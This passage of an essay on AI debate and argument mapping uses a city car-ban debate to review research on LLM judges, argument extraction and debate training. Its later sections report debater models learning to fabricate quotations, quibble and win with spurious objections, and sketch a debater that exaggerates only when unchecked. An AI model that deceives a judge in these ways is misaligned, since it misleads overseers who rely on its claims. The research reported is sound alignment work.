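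His argument needs some adjustment for value questions. A skin lesion has a correct diagnosis, so an experimenter can count how often people follow wrong advice, but nobody can do that for the car ban. His point about attention still applies. A councillor who leans towards closure could find her view on a map, then see the objection about disabled residents and the permit scheme offered in response. If she were given a verdict for closure instead, she would have less reason to look for objections.

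Miller also lists six things good decision support should do, and admits that evaluative AI does not do one of them, which is to identify how each option would help or harm the people affected. That is a serious gap for a value question. A map drawn from a debate might partly fill it, since debaters have a motive to name the people the other side's policy would hurt.

### Automated judges on divided questions

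In training, a model would do most of the judging. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), Radharapu, Revel and colleagues at Meta tested how models judge questions on which people disagree. They gathered about 900 questions from ten datasets, covering seven kinds of disagreement, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Where a dataset recorded people's answers, they generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people had given the same answer.

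Radharapu and colleagues tested five models in three roles. As an answerer, a model could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As a judge, it read a short argument for each side, written by another copy of itself, and either compared the two, with a tie allowed, or scored them separately from 0 to 10. In the debate role, two copies argued opposite sides for three rounds and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers counted a model as neutral when it called the question debatable, declared a tie or gave equal scores.

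The table shows how often each model was neutral on 100 controversies from the website ProCon, such as American policy on undocumented migrants who arrived as children.

| Model | Answering | Comparing two arguments | Scoring each separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 90% | 1% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 0.3% | 32% | 17% |
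| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 0.3% | 26% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 13% | 30% | 38% |

Other subjects mostly followed the same pattern. On one set of moral dilemmas, GPT-4o was neutral 84% of the time when answering and 30% when judging debates. But on puzzles about which of two explanations fits a story, Llama 3.1 8B was neutral 10% of the time when answering and 59% when judging debates. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also often more neutral when scoring arguments separately than when answering.

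Changing the debaters made little difference to how often a judge declared a tie. Radharapu and colleagues infer that a model's stance is probably built in, whatever the debaters argue. Tie rates don't quite establish that, because a judge could declare ties just as often while switching which side it favors. But if they are right, the verdict mostly reflects the opinion the judge held before the debate.

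The neutral answers in the first column depended on the models having "debatable" as an option. Without it, GPT-4o's neutrality on questions with conflicting evidence online fell from 85% to 31%. The judges could also declare a tie, so the comparison between roles is fair, but models in ordinary use are probably less neutral than the first column suggests.

A judge can also pick a winner without taking a side. The instructions asked judges about helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so a judge could consider a controversy unresolved and still find one argument better written. Radharapu and colleagues do describe judges relying on substance, for example by reasoning that saving more lives settles a moral dilemma. But if some of the choices were about quality, they would be reasonable scores for the debaters and poor verdicts on the question, which is a reason to separate scores from verdicts.

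The five models are also old, and newer ones may do better. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models answered questions about court opinions and dissents and could choose "Unknown/Hard to Say". Every model chose it more often when three human readers split two to one than when they agreed, and more often still when all three differed. Those models were labelling texts, not judging debates, but the result suggests that a model can detect when people are divided. A defender of verdicts could try to train judges to declare ties on such questions. That would stop the judge from taking sides, but a council given a tie would still not learn why people disagree.

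Radharapu and colleagues don't want neutrality everywhere. Countries differ on whether drinking alcohol should be legal, and a developer may reasonably want a model to follow the local law.

### What a map gives the decision-maker

Critics can object that the council asked for advice and got only a map of the arguments. Supporters can reply that most of the work of advising comes before the recommendation. In the car debate, local verdicts would replace the 40 per cent forecast with the measured 15 per cent, along with a warning that the measurement comes from August. The permit scheme would resolve much of the objection about disabled residents. The councillors would no longer be arguing about buses, but they would still have to decide whether cleaner air justifies making some people ask permission to drive in and turning others away.

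A map can also support advice that starts from the reader's own values. *AI as IA* (2025) describes a moral adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed in 2018, which would work out what a person's stated values imply. A councillor who said that access to the hospital mattered most to her could learn which version of the closure protects it. That verdict would be conditional on her values, and a colleague with other priorities would get a different one. *AI as IA* contrasts this adviser with the proposal by Lara and Deckers (2020) for an AI that acts like Socrates and prompts people to think more carefully, and a map would suit either approach.

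The council would then vote, so the question would still get an answer, and it would come from people whom residents can question and remove. The map would record the reasons on both sides. Miller recommends keeping such a record, including the rejected options, so that people can reconsider a decision when the evidence changes. If the city bought electric buses, the council could check the map to see which claims the purchase affected.

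A map of the arguments can still mislead. It may omit important views, though researchers have ways to measure how many views an answer covers. It may also present a weak case as equal to a strong one. Boyd complains that popular debates between doctors and opponents of vaccination do this.

A map of the arguments also takes time to use. Irving and Askell give the example of a driver whose brakes have failed and who must swerve left or right at once. They think the decisions that matter most to long-term safety usually have a safe default, which is to do nothing while people deliberate. If a council does nothing, the cars and the pollution stay, so it can't treat delay as neutral. Miller accepts Bluster's kind of advice when the stakes are low or time is short, and recommends evaluative AI for rarer, higher-stakes decisions by people who must answer for them. A council's vote on its city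 centre fits the second description, because such votes are rare, the council has weeks to prepare, and it faces its residents afterwards.

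## How a debate transcript becomes an argument map

The procedure below draws on how people map arguments by hand and on recent research on extracting arguments by machine.

### Mapping by hand

Kunz and Rittel (1970), in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*, proposed a scheme called Issue-Based Information Systems (IBIS). They meant it to help groups plan and coordinate political decisions, according to their summary on CogNexus' *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*. In *Issue-Based Information Systems for Design* (1988), an issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or objects to a position or to another argument. Work on one issue raises others, which people treat the same way. In the car debate, the issue is whether to close the centre, and the positions are Yes and No. The permit scheme raises the new issue of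 who should qualify.

Robert Horn and his colleagues tried mapping on a much larger scale in the 1990s. They spent about five years reading more than 400 books and articles from the academic debate over whether computers can think. DebateGraph's *Can computers think?* describes the result as seven paper maps, each three feet by four, with more than 800 arguments by over 300 thinkers. *Visual maps of the historical arguments in the topic, "Can computers think?"* lists the question each map covers, such as whether computers have to be conscious to think. Horn wrote in *Using Argumentation Analysis To Examine History And Status Of A Major Debate* (1998) that he wanted to see how to map such an extensive debate, and whether students, teachers and scholars would find the map useful.

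Kialo Edu is a website where students build maps of pros and cons. Its guide *Marking a Claim for Review* lists faults that users can flag, including a claim that makes more than one point, repeats another claim, or neither supports nor refutes the claim above it. As a user types, the site shows the most similar existing claims, as *Avoiding Duplicate Claims* explains. If a claim matters in two places, the user links it to both, and any later change appears in both.

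*Handy hints for making arguments*, a guide for students, adds that each box should contain one sentence that could be true or false and that makes sense on its own. Words such as "because" and "so" should be left out, since the links between boxes show those relationships. The true-or-false rule is awkward for value claims, because philosophers disagree about whether a sentence like "freedom is worth something" can be true. For a map of a value question, it is enough that a reader could accept or reject the sentence.

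### Seven steps

Someone who starts with a debate transcript could proceed as follows:

1. Split the transcript into claims that each make one point.
2. Merge claims that restate each other.
3. Supply premises that the debaters relied on without stating them, and mark these as added.
4. Link each claim to the claim it supports or attacks.
5. Mark each claim as factual or evaluative. An evaluative claim is one about what matters.
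6. Record what each side conceded and what it left unanswered.
7. Ask each debater to check the map of its own case.

The six statements in the car debate contain 15 claims, or a few more if the mapmaker splits them finely. Statement 3 contains three: that the trial closure took place in August, when few people commute; that pollution would fall by more during the rest of the year; and that even a 15 per cent fall would spare children a harm they did nothing to cause.

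The debate is too short for the debaters to repeat themselves much, but two claims look like duplicates. The Yes debater says that fewer residents would fall ill, and later that the closure would spare children a harm. Merging these claims would lose the point about fairness, that the children didn't cause the pollution.

Unstated premises need more care, because the mapmaker has to word them for the debater. The Yes debater's argument needs the premise that preventing illness is a reason to restrict driving, but the debater never said it. A careless or hostile mapmaker might instead write "the city should prevent illness at any cost", which is much easier to attack. The map should therefore mark added premises, and the debaters should check them.

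Unanswered claims are also hard to record accurately. The Yes debater never defended the 40 per cent forecast after the No debater criticised it, perhaps because it had no defence, or perhaps because it preferred to use its turn on children's health. The No debater spoke last, so nobody could answer statement 6. Marking the claims in that statement as unanswered would make them look stronger only because of the speaking order, so the map below marks them "last turn".

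In the final step, each debater should say only whether its own claims appear on the map as it meant them. If the Yes debater asks to replace 40 per cent with a lower figure, that is a change of position, so the mapmaker should record it as a concession and keep the original claim visible. Neither debater should edit the other's claims.

### The car debate as a map

Each line below shows how a claim relates to the one it sits under. "Assumes" marks a premise that the claim above relies on. The numbers match the numbered statements in the transcript.

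- The city should close its centre to private cars. (left open)
  - Supports: Fewer residents would fall ill with asthma and heart disease. (fact, 1)
    - Assumes: Preventing illness is a reason to restrict driving. (value, added)
    - Supports: The closure would cut nitrogen dioxide in the centre by 40 per cent. (fact, 1)
      - Assumes: Nitrogen dioxide contributes to asthma and heart disease. (fact, added)
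      - Attacks: The forecast of 40 per cent assumed electric buses, which the city has not bought. (fact, 2, unanswered)
      - Attacks: During last summer's trial closure, monitors recorded a fall of 15 per cent. (fact, 2)
        - Attacks: Pollution would fall by more than 15 per cent during the rest of the year. (fact, 3, unanswered)
          - Supports: The trial ran in August, when few people commute. (fact, 3, unanswered)
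    - Supports: The centre would keep nearly all of the cleaner air if disabled drivers had permits. (fact, 5, unanswered)
  - Supports: Even a 15 per cent fall would spare children in the centre a harm they did nothing to cause. (fact, 3, unanswered)
    - Assumes: People should not have to bear a harm that they did nothing to cause. (value, added)
  - Attacks: The closure would cut some disabled residents off from the hospital and their friends. (fact, 4)
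    - Supports: Some disabled residents can neither walk in from the edge of the centre nor use a bus. (fact, 4, unanswered)
    - Assumes: A modest gain in other people's health does not justify cutting disabled residents off. (value, 4, unanswered)
    - Attacks: Permits would let disabled residents keep their access. (fact, 5, conceded for those who qualify)
      - Attacks: Permits would help only people who qualify. (fact, 6, last turn)
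  - Attacks: People who do not qualify would lose the freedom to drive to a public place without asking leave. (fact, 6, last turn)
    - Assumes: The freedom to drive without asking leave is worth something whatever the monitors show. (value, 6, last turn)

"Supports" and "attacks" always refer to the claim one level up in the hierarchy, which can confuse readers. In an example map about pineapple on pizza from feeldothink's *colour-coded discussion diagrams in Kialo*, the claim "you shouldn't add anything sweet to a pizza" is a pro, although it is an argument against pineapple, because it supports the claim that pineapple ruins the taste. In the car map, the line about permits is an attack, although it helps the case for closure.

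Only two of the debaters' 15 claims are about values, and the No debater made both. The Yes debater relied on values just as much but left them unstated. If the mapmaker skipped step 3, the map would make it look as if one side was arguing from evidence and the other from principle.

Some software already does part of this. In *ARGSBASE* (Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib, 2026), a user and two language models take turns discussing a topic while another model moderates, and the user speaks at least once every three turns. A further model, DeepSeek R1, stays out of the discussion and keeps running lists of the main topics, points of agreement, open questions and arguments. Its instructions for the argument map call for each claim and the premises that support it, but do not call for attacks. A map of the car debate made to those instructions might therefore leave out how the permit scheme bears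 on the claim about disabled residents.

Twelve people tried the tool, and all of them said it helped them consider several perspectives. They also recommended making the argument map more intuitive, and one found the other lists easier to understand. Turkstra and colleagues collected these impressions but did not measure the maps' accuracy. They noticed that the models were sometimes sycophantic and sometimes disagreed only superficially, both of which would leave little to map.

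### Why one debate is not enough

A trained debater pursues only the line of argument it expects to win with, so a map made from one debate contains a single path through the tree of possible arguments. Nobody in the car debate mentioned shopkeepers, the traffic that would move to neighbouring streets, or the cost of enforcement. Holding many debates that start from different branches fills in more of the map.

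The number of debates grows quickly. Suppose every claim could draw three worthwhile replies, and debates run four levels below the opening answer. The levels then contain 3, 9, 27 and 81 claims, for a total of 120. Each debate follows one path to the bottom, so covering the tree takes 81 debates. If the system ran each one from the start, the debaters would make 324 statements, 204 of them repeats. If it saved every branch and continued from there, they would make only 120.

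Generating 120 short statements is easy compared with having people review them. If a person took ten minutes to judge each debate, 81 debates would take 13 and a half hours. Comparing every pair of claims to find duplicates would take 7,140 comparisons. With six levels, the length of the car debate, the tree would have 729 paths and 1,092 claims, which is too many for a councillor to read.

So the system has to choose branches. It could drop replies that add nothing new. *ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which builds argument graphs from discussions among language models, does this by scoring how similar two sentences are in meaning. It discards a new argument that is too close to one on the level above, or to another reply to the same claim. If this would discard every candidate, it keeps the least similar one. This method could mistake an opposing reply for a repeat, since "15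 per cent is too low" and "15 per cent is too high" differ by only one word.

Another option is to hold further debates only on claims a judge is unsure about. This would avoid debating whether the city has bought electric buses, which one phone call could settle. It works less well for value claims, because a judge may feel sure that freedom to drive matters little and so close the branch that some councillors care about most.

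The system could also assign each debater to speak for a group the policy affects, such as shopkeepers or bus drivers. Two new personas brought new reasons to Zohny's ventilator panels, which suggests that this could add reasons to a map. However, someone would have to decide which groups to include.

Keeping two replies to each claim instead of three would reduce the tree to 16 debates and 30 claims. The rule for removing the third reply would also determine which arguments the council never hears. Keeping the two replies that a judge finds strongest would repeat the selection that made a single transcript inadequate.

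### How well language models do the steps

Splitting is the step with good evidence from real debates. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to pick out the premises in Chinese competitive debates. On a sample, the model's choices agreed with people's 86% of the time. After correcting for chance agreement, the score was 0.71, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for studying many debates at once, but a map of a single debate would probably contain some mistakes.

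Linking is much harder. *From Argument Components to Graphs* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) used 402 persuasive essays in which people had marked the claims and links. A system received two passages from the same paragraph and had to classify whether one supported the other, attacked it, or did neither. The test covered 2,407 pairs from 80 essays. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and are high only if a system finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. The first column averages the other three.

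| Method | Average | Support | Attack | No link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, an older model trained on the essays | 0.522 | 0.610 | 0.167 | 0.788 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked directly | 0.549 | 0.623 | 0.340 | 0.683 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning before it answers | 0.578 | 0.635 | 0.412 | 0.688 |
| Debate about every pair | 0.561 | 0.609 | 0.378 | 0.697 |
| Debate about uncertain pairs only | 0.585 | 0.630 | 0.427 | 0.698 |

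In the last two rows, two copies of a model argued for the two most likely labels and a stronger model decided. Debating every pair improved 249 answers and made 236 worse. When the first model was confident, the debate mostly introduced unnecessary doubt. Limiting debate to the 332 pairs the first model was least sure about improved 84 answers and made 48 worse.

The best score for attacks was still only 0.427, and a missing attack seriously distorts a map. If the link from the permit scheme were lost, the objection about disabled residents would appear unanswered. The score is unreliable because the test had only 42 attacking pairs, and Baba and Chudziak did not check whether their small lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance. Newer models may do better. The essays also differ from debates, because each writer is building a single case, whereas debaters attack each other all the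 time.

In a debate, unlike in an essay, the system can ask the debaters how their arguments connect. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026), each model writes an argument and declares whether it supports or attacks the main claim. At the next level, it also names the argument it is replying to. If AI debaters did the same, the mapmaker would start with most of the links. A debater might mislabel a link to its own advantage, but its opponent could object.

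Language models can also supply some unstated links. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (Vasileiou, Rago and colleagues, 2026) describes work in which a model inserts the missing "because" or "however" between sentences before another system looks for relations. These words help to find the link, though the mapmaker would later delete them, as the guide for students advises.

The same paper warns about chaining steps. It cites a study in which language models did well on the separate stages of preparing an argumentative essay but worse when the output of one stage fed the next. Even if each of the seven steps handled 90 per cent of claims correctly, fewer than half the claims would be handled correctly at all seven, assuming the errors were independent.

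Having a model check the graph can catch some of the errors. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), who also tested linking, took 112 short texts with human-made argument graphs for *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They damaged copies of the graphs, for example by deleting a required entry, pointing a link at a claim that didn't exist, or making claims support each other in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash checked each graph three times and caught 96% to 100% of each kind of damage in at least one of the three checks.

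The language model also wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 undamaged graphs, and for about 6% of the undamaged graphs it gave a different verdict when shown the same graph again. A simple program found all the damage, flagged no undamaged graphs and took about a thousandth of a second, compared with almost three seconds for the model. Bąba and Chudziak therefore propose running exact checks on every graph, using a language model for what those checks can't decide, adding a debate only if the model is unsure, and leaving the remaining cases to people.

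A program can check that a map of the car debate has no circles and that the words of each quoted claim occur in the transcript, but it can't decide whether "the city should prevent illness at any cost" is a fair reading of the Yes debater. Vasileiou and colleagues recommend storing a pointer from each claim to its source text, and the statement numbers in the car map serve as these pointers. The 112 graphs were also small, with three to ten claims each, while the car map already has 19, including the top one.

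They found that when a field had a fixed list of permitted entries, the model that built the graphs always kept to it. When the instructions described the permitted entries only loosely, 24 of the 112 graphs contained an invalid one. A mapmaker should therefore give the model a closed list of labels, such as fact or value.

### Which values AI debaters bring up

Even an accurate map omits whatever the debaters never mention. Li and colleagues compared AI debates with human ones on 60 topics from a collection of Chinese competitive debates. The AI debaters were four general models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and one system designed for debating. The researchers sorted the premises by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include security, tradition, self-direction (which covers freedom of choice) and universalism (which covers equality, justice and the environment).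 A value counted as present in a debate if at least 5% of the debate's appeals were to that value.

Human debates contained 4.9 of the ten values on average, and the AI debates contained between 5.4 and 5.6, so the AI debaters did not have a narrower range, at least by this measure. They did emphasise different values, and an AI debate typically shared about two of the three most prominent values in a human debate on the same topic.

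The AI debaters also appealed to more values in each speech. On the motion "Love is a necessity for humanity", the human speakers appealed mostly to care for others and universal concerns. The specialised debating system appealed to care, pleasure, conformity, achievement, security, autonomy and novelty. Members of university debate teams, who didn't know which debates were human, judged the human debate better focused in 74% of the comparisons that included one. They rated GPT-5.4 slightly higher than the human speakers for making its values clear.

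The broad range of values is useful for a map, and the lack of focus is mostly a nuisance, since a speech with seven values takes more work to split. A language model labelled the values behind these counts. It had an F1 score of 0.82 against human labels, and most of its mistakes were marking values that people had not, which could inflate everyone's counts.

The ten categories are also much broader than individual considerations. Clean air and access for disabled residents could both fall under universalism, so a debate might score well on values without mentioning disabled residents. The models were also instructed to debate, not trained against each other for a judge's reward. Such training might teach debaters to drop any value that doesn't help them win.

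### Giving each claim a number

Once a map exists, it is tempting to calculate what it adds up to. A quantitative argumentation framework does this by giving each claim a starting strength between 0 and 1 and adjusting it for the claims that support or attack it. Han and colleagues use a rule called DF-QuAD, which works from the bottom of the map upwards:

1. Subtract each attacker's strength from 1 and multiply the results. If there are no attackers, use 1.
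2. Do the same for the supporters.
3. Subtract the supporters' product from the attackers' product.
4. If the difference is positive, move the claim that fraction of the way from its starting strength towards 1. If it is negative, move it that fraction of the way towards 0.

In a simplified map of the car debate, with invented strengths, the top claim is that the city should close the centre to cars, and it starts at 0.5. The health claim (0.8) supports it, while the claims about disabled residents (0.7) and lost freedom (0.6) attack it. The permit scheme (0.6) attacks the claim about disabled residents.

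The calculation starts with the permit scheme. For the claim about disabled residents, the attackers' product is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the supporters' product is 1 because the claim has no supporters. The difference is −0.6, so the claim falls by 60 per cent, from 0.7 to 0.28. For the top claim, the attackers' product is 0.72 × 0.4 = 0.288 and the supporters' product is 0.2. The difference of 0.088 raises the top claim from 0.5 to 0.544.

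Han and colleagues treat a top claim as true if it reaches 0.5, so by their rule the city should close the centre. If another councillor agrees about everything except freedom, which she rates at 0.9, the attackers' product becomes 0.72 × 0.1 = 0.072, the difference becomes −0.128, and the top claim drops to 0.436, so the city should keep its cars. The facts are the same in both cases. The verdict changed because the value given to freedom changed, and whoever chose the starting numbers had already set that value.

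Giving the top claim a strength score therefore produces a verdict again. Leaving out the cut-off doesn't help much, because a reader who sees 0.544 will still understand that the arguments for closure came out slightly ahead. The decimal places may even make the score look like a measurement.

The strengths in real systems come from language models. Han and colleagues tested theirs on 2,186 cases from six collections of debates, where it had to predict outcomes such as the winner of a debate or a Supreme Court case. It was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the same language model without the framework. But the top claim's starting strength came from a separate model's guess at the answer. When the researchers started the top claim at a neutral 0.5 instead, accuracy fell to 74.7%, so most of the gain depended on that guess, which was made before the system weighed any arguments.

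Small changes to a map can also reverse the result. In one example, the system had to predict which side gained more audience support in a debate about whether sport should allow performance-enhancing drugs. The top claim scored 0.492 with two of the rebuttals disconnected and 0.526 with them connected, which gave the right prediction. Models often misjudge attacks, so a value map could easily have two such links wrong.

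*ARGORA* uses this sensitivity to explain decisions. Several copies of a language model answer a question, and each answer becomes the top of its own map. The system calculates a strength for each answer, then removes one link at a time and recalculates to show which arguments the result depends on. A council could use this to find the claims most worth checking. With three copies of GPT-4o mini, the method answered 88.2% of questions about common misconceptions correctly, compared with 79.2% when the model answered alone. On medical questions it did no better than a majority vote.

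Jin and colleagues also compare the winning answer with that of a judge, a language model that reads the discussion but not the scores. If the judge gives a different answer with enough confidence, the system can cut a link so that the judge's answer wins. That may be sensible for medical questions, where the judge could be right, but on the car ban it would mean changing the map to fit the judge's political opinion.

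The arithmetic is safer for the factual claims lower in the map. Suppose the 40 per cent forecast starts with a strength of 0.6. The objection about the missing electric buses attacks it with a strength of 0.9 and the one about the trial closure with 0.8, but the point about August, at 0.5, halves the trial objection's strength to 0.4. The forecast's strength then falls to 0.036. This result concerns only the forecast, so the council can use it however much its members value freedom.

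## Whether debaters can be trained when no answer is declared right

The quality of the map depends on the debaters who supply its arguments, and debaters learn from their scores. If the judge doesn't declare an answer to the car ban question, training needs some other signal to make the debaters honest and thorough.

Irving and colleagues suggested instructing judges to reward whoever said the most useful true thing, which could replace judging which answer is right. A debater's contribution can be useful whichever answer it supports. A judge who wants the centre closed to cars could still pick the debater arguing No for pointing out that the forecast assumed electric buses, and a judge who wants to keep the cars could make the same choice.

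The two judges might still disagree about what is useful. In the holiday debate, the traveller is the judge, so a statement is useful if it helps the traveller choose. But the car ban affects people who care about different things. A judge who attaches no importance to driving would see little use in statement 6, about asking permission to drive, and debaters trained by this judge would stop making that point. The instruction could say that a statement is useful if it would matter to any of the people deciding, but then the judge would have to guess what matters to others.

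A developer could turn the instruction into scores in at least five ways:

1. Give verdicts on questions with checkable answers, and ask for unscored arguments on value questions.
2. Give local verdicts on factual claims and on whether rebuttals succeed.
3. Compare each statement with a rival statement.
4. Reward coverage, by comparing how many new considerations each side adds.
5. Reward a debater for describing a view in words that people who hold it accept.

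The points in the examples below are invented. They show what each scheme would encourage in the car debate.

### Verdicts on checkable questions only

Under this scheme, the debaters train on mathematics, programming or reading comprehension, where researchers can check the judge's verdicts. They then argue about cars with the habits they learned, and the judge never scores that debate.

Debaters with different habits can earn the same score. Suppose a consistent debater claims only what it can support, while a selective debater does so when someone can check the answer but exaggerates when nobody can. They behave the same way in 1,000 debates about mathematics, so they get the same score. On the car ban, the consistent debater reports the 15 per cent fall found in the trial and the selective one claims 40 per cent, but both get 0 because nobody scores that debate.

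Suppose the developer adds 50 debates on value questions, and the judge deducts a point for every false claim that the opponent exposes. If the selective debater makes one false claim in each debate and opponents expose half of them, it loses 25 points, while the consistent debater loses none. A small amount of scoring on value questions would therefore give the two debaters different scores, but it would also change the scheme.

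### What training to win has achieved

The scheme also assumes that training with verdicts works where answers are checkable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first positive result. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, debated a question about a short story, one defending the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the researchers had trained on earlier human judgments, and it could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Each debater gave two speeches and was rewarded according to the judge's final confidence in its side, regardless of which answer was correct.

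During training, the debaters' win rate against other versions of themselves rose from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by four percentage points. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story.

For comparison, the researchers trained a "consultant", a model that argues for one side with no opponent. It became more persuasive too, but its judge became no more accurate. It quoted less than before, and almost all the quotations in its second speech repeated those in its first. Training against an opponent therefore seems to have pushed the debaters towards using evidence.

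Most of the benefit of debate came from having both cases side by side, which a map also provides, and much less came from the opponent's rebuttals. Over all stages of training, judges were right 77% of the time after a debate and 68% after reading one consultant. They were right 75% of the time after reading two consultants, one for each side, who had not seen each other's speeches.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested judges with newer models and did no training. A proposer solved a programming problem or logic puzzle, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only from the proposer. The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1, out of 100. This measure averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions,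 so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance, and simpler instructions cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right from wrong and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge mostly reported that the critic disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. In a rewritten post from June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*,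 they added mathematics and described the condition as a minimum level of judge capability.

In the newest training result, from Google DeepMind's experiment with Alice and Bob, adding Bob as a critic raised accuracy by about 45% as much as training on correct answers did. Kenton and colleagues also found that with Bob, the judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Without Bob, the judge got steadily worse, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

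Irving and colleagues had worried that debaters might become honest, forget how to expose lies, and then start lying again. To look for such cycles, Kenton and colleagues made versions of Alice play versions of Bob from slightly earlier or later in training, and they saw no clear sign of them. The evidence is thin, because they ran only three training runs without Bob, four with Bob and one with correct answers. They also note that their statistics overstate the certainty that debate did better, because answers to the same problem are not independent.

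Bob's training had less encouraging results. In some runs the researchers told Bob to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because conceding earned no reward. It learned to point out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. When the judge was weakened so that it could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, Bob routinely made up quotations from Alice.

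A rebuttal from Alice helped that weakened judge, and her accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the standard judge. But both players also became more aggressive, using bold type and capital letters. Kenton and colleagues also describe a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which training made solutions more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

So training to win can make answers modestly more accurate when the debaters are carefully limited. It also makes their behavior depend more on the score than on their instructions. A developer who asks such debaters for a fair map of the car debate is relying on an instruction similar to the one Bob abandoned.

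### Whether honesty carries over

There is some reason to think that the wrong skill, convincing a judge, would carry over best to new questions. Kenton and colleagues repeated their experiment with a fifth of the training problems. A model trained on correct answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. The gap was smaller for a model trained on the judge's votes. They infer that convincing a judge is easier to generalise than mathematics, perhaps because a judge makes the same mistakes whatever the question. Debaters might therefore come to the car ban already knowing a lot about what impresses judges.

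Another of their experiments is more hopeful. They told Alice to give wrong answers, or told both players to mislead the judge, and then trained them as usual. Alice learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, reaching about the same peak accuracy as before. This shows that training can override a bad instruction while the rewards continue, but not what a debater does on a new kind of question when they stop.

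Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, doubts the argument that if debate made a model truthful, users could ask it what they ought to do and trust the answer. He says nobody knows how to supply the training signal for such questions. Mapping the arguments is less demanding, since the debaters only have to describe the considerations accurately, but the accuracy they learn in training still has to carry over to value questions.

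To test this directly, researchers could write a dossier for each of, say, 100 invented policy questions, listing facts and a dozen considerations. The debaters would read the dossier but the judge would not, as in the short-story experiment. Because the researchers wrote the dossiers, they could count the false factual claims in each transcript and the considerations that appeared on the map. They would compare debaters trained only on mathematics and reading with the same models before training, and with models trained on the same subjects without an opponent.

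If honesty carried over, the trained debaters would make fewer false claims about the dossiers than either comparison group. Three variations would make the result more convincing:

- Tell the debaters that nobody will score them, since that is how they would work for a council.
- Use a different judge. Arnesen and colleagues did this with an untrained GPT-4o. The debaters' success with one judge almost perfectly predicted their success with the other (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51.
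- Plant a false claim that favours each debater's side, and see whether the debater repeats it.

A debater could pass every test of accuracy and still leave out considerations that don't help its case, so researchers need to measure false claims and omissions separately. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question about their results is whether they transfer to subjects without verifiable answers.

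### Local verdicts

The middle position is to score the debaters by local verdicts, as the original proposal already does for exposed misleading statements.

A judge might score the invented debate this way, giving one side a point and taking one from the other for each ruling. No gains a point because its objection to the 40 per cent forecast stands. Yes gains one because its objection that the 15 per cent comes from August also stands, and another because the permit scheme does preserve access for disabled residents who qualify. The judge does not score the value of driving freely. Yes finishes on +1 and No on −1.

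Each debater could have scored higher by being more careful. If No had mentioned that the trial ran in August, it would have finished on 0. If Yes had claimed only that pollution would fall, without the forecast, it would have finished on +2. A judge who opposes the closure could give these same scores, because they record how well the debaters argued about buses, trials and permits.

There is a good case for this arrangement. Michael points out that one model can stand in for human judges when everyone shares the norm it applies, and he thinks people could share reasonable norms for truthfulness. A single judge can't represent everyone's values, because those differ. Local verdicts use the judge only to apply the shared norms, so one judge could train debaters for every council, whatever its politics.

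The theory of debate also fits local claims better than it fits the main question, because it assumes that human judgment gives one fixed answer. That is reasonable when the question is whether the forecast assumed electric buses.

The experiments support this. In the three pairs where debate worked, Elasky and colleagues found that judges who heard a critic approved wrong solutions 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before. A map needs that kind of filter, which removes false claims without losing many true ones. It also needs the two conditions the researchers identified, which a developer could check beforehand by testing the critic and the judge on factual claims whose truth is already known.

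Finally, the Yes debater would no longer lose the whole debate if it lost the argument about the forecast. It would lose one point, and its claim about children would still go on the map.

The scheme has weaknesses of its own, starting with silence. A debater that makes no factual claims can't lose a ruling. "Children deserve clean air" is safe, and "pollution would fall by 15 per cent" is not, so debaters might drift towards slogans. The judge could counter this by paying for every factual claim that survives the debate, but then exaggeration might pay. Suppose surviving claims earn more when they would matter more, with 2 points for a 40 per cent fall and 1 point for 15 per cent, and an exposed claim costs 1 point. If the chance of exposure is p, then claiming 40 per cent is worth on average

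2(1 − p) − p = 2 − 3p

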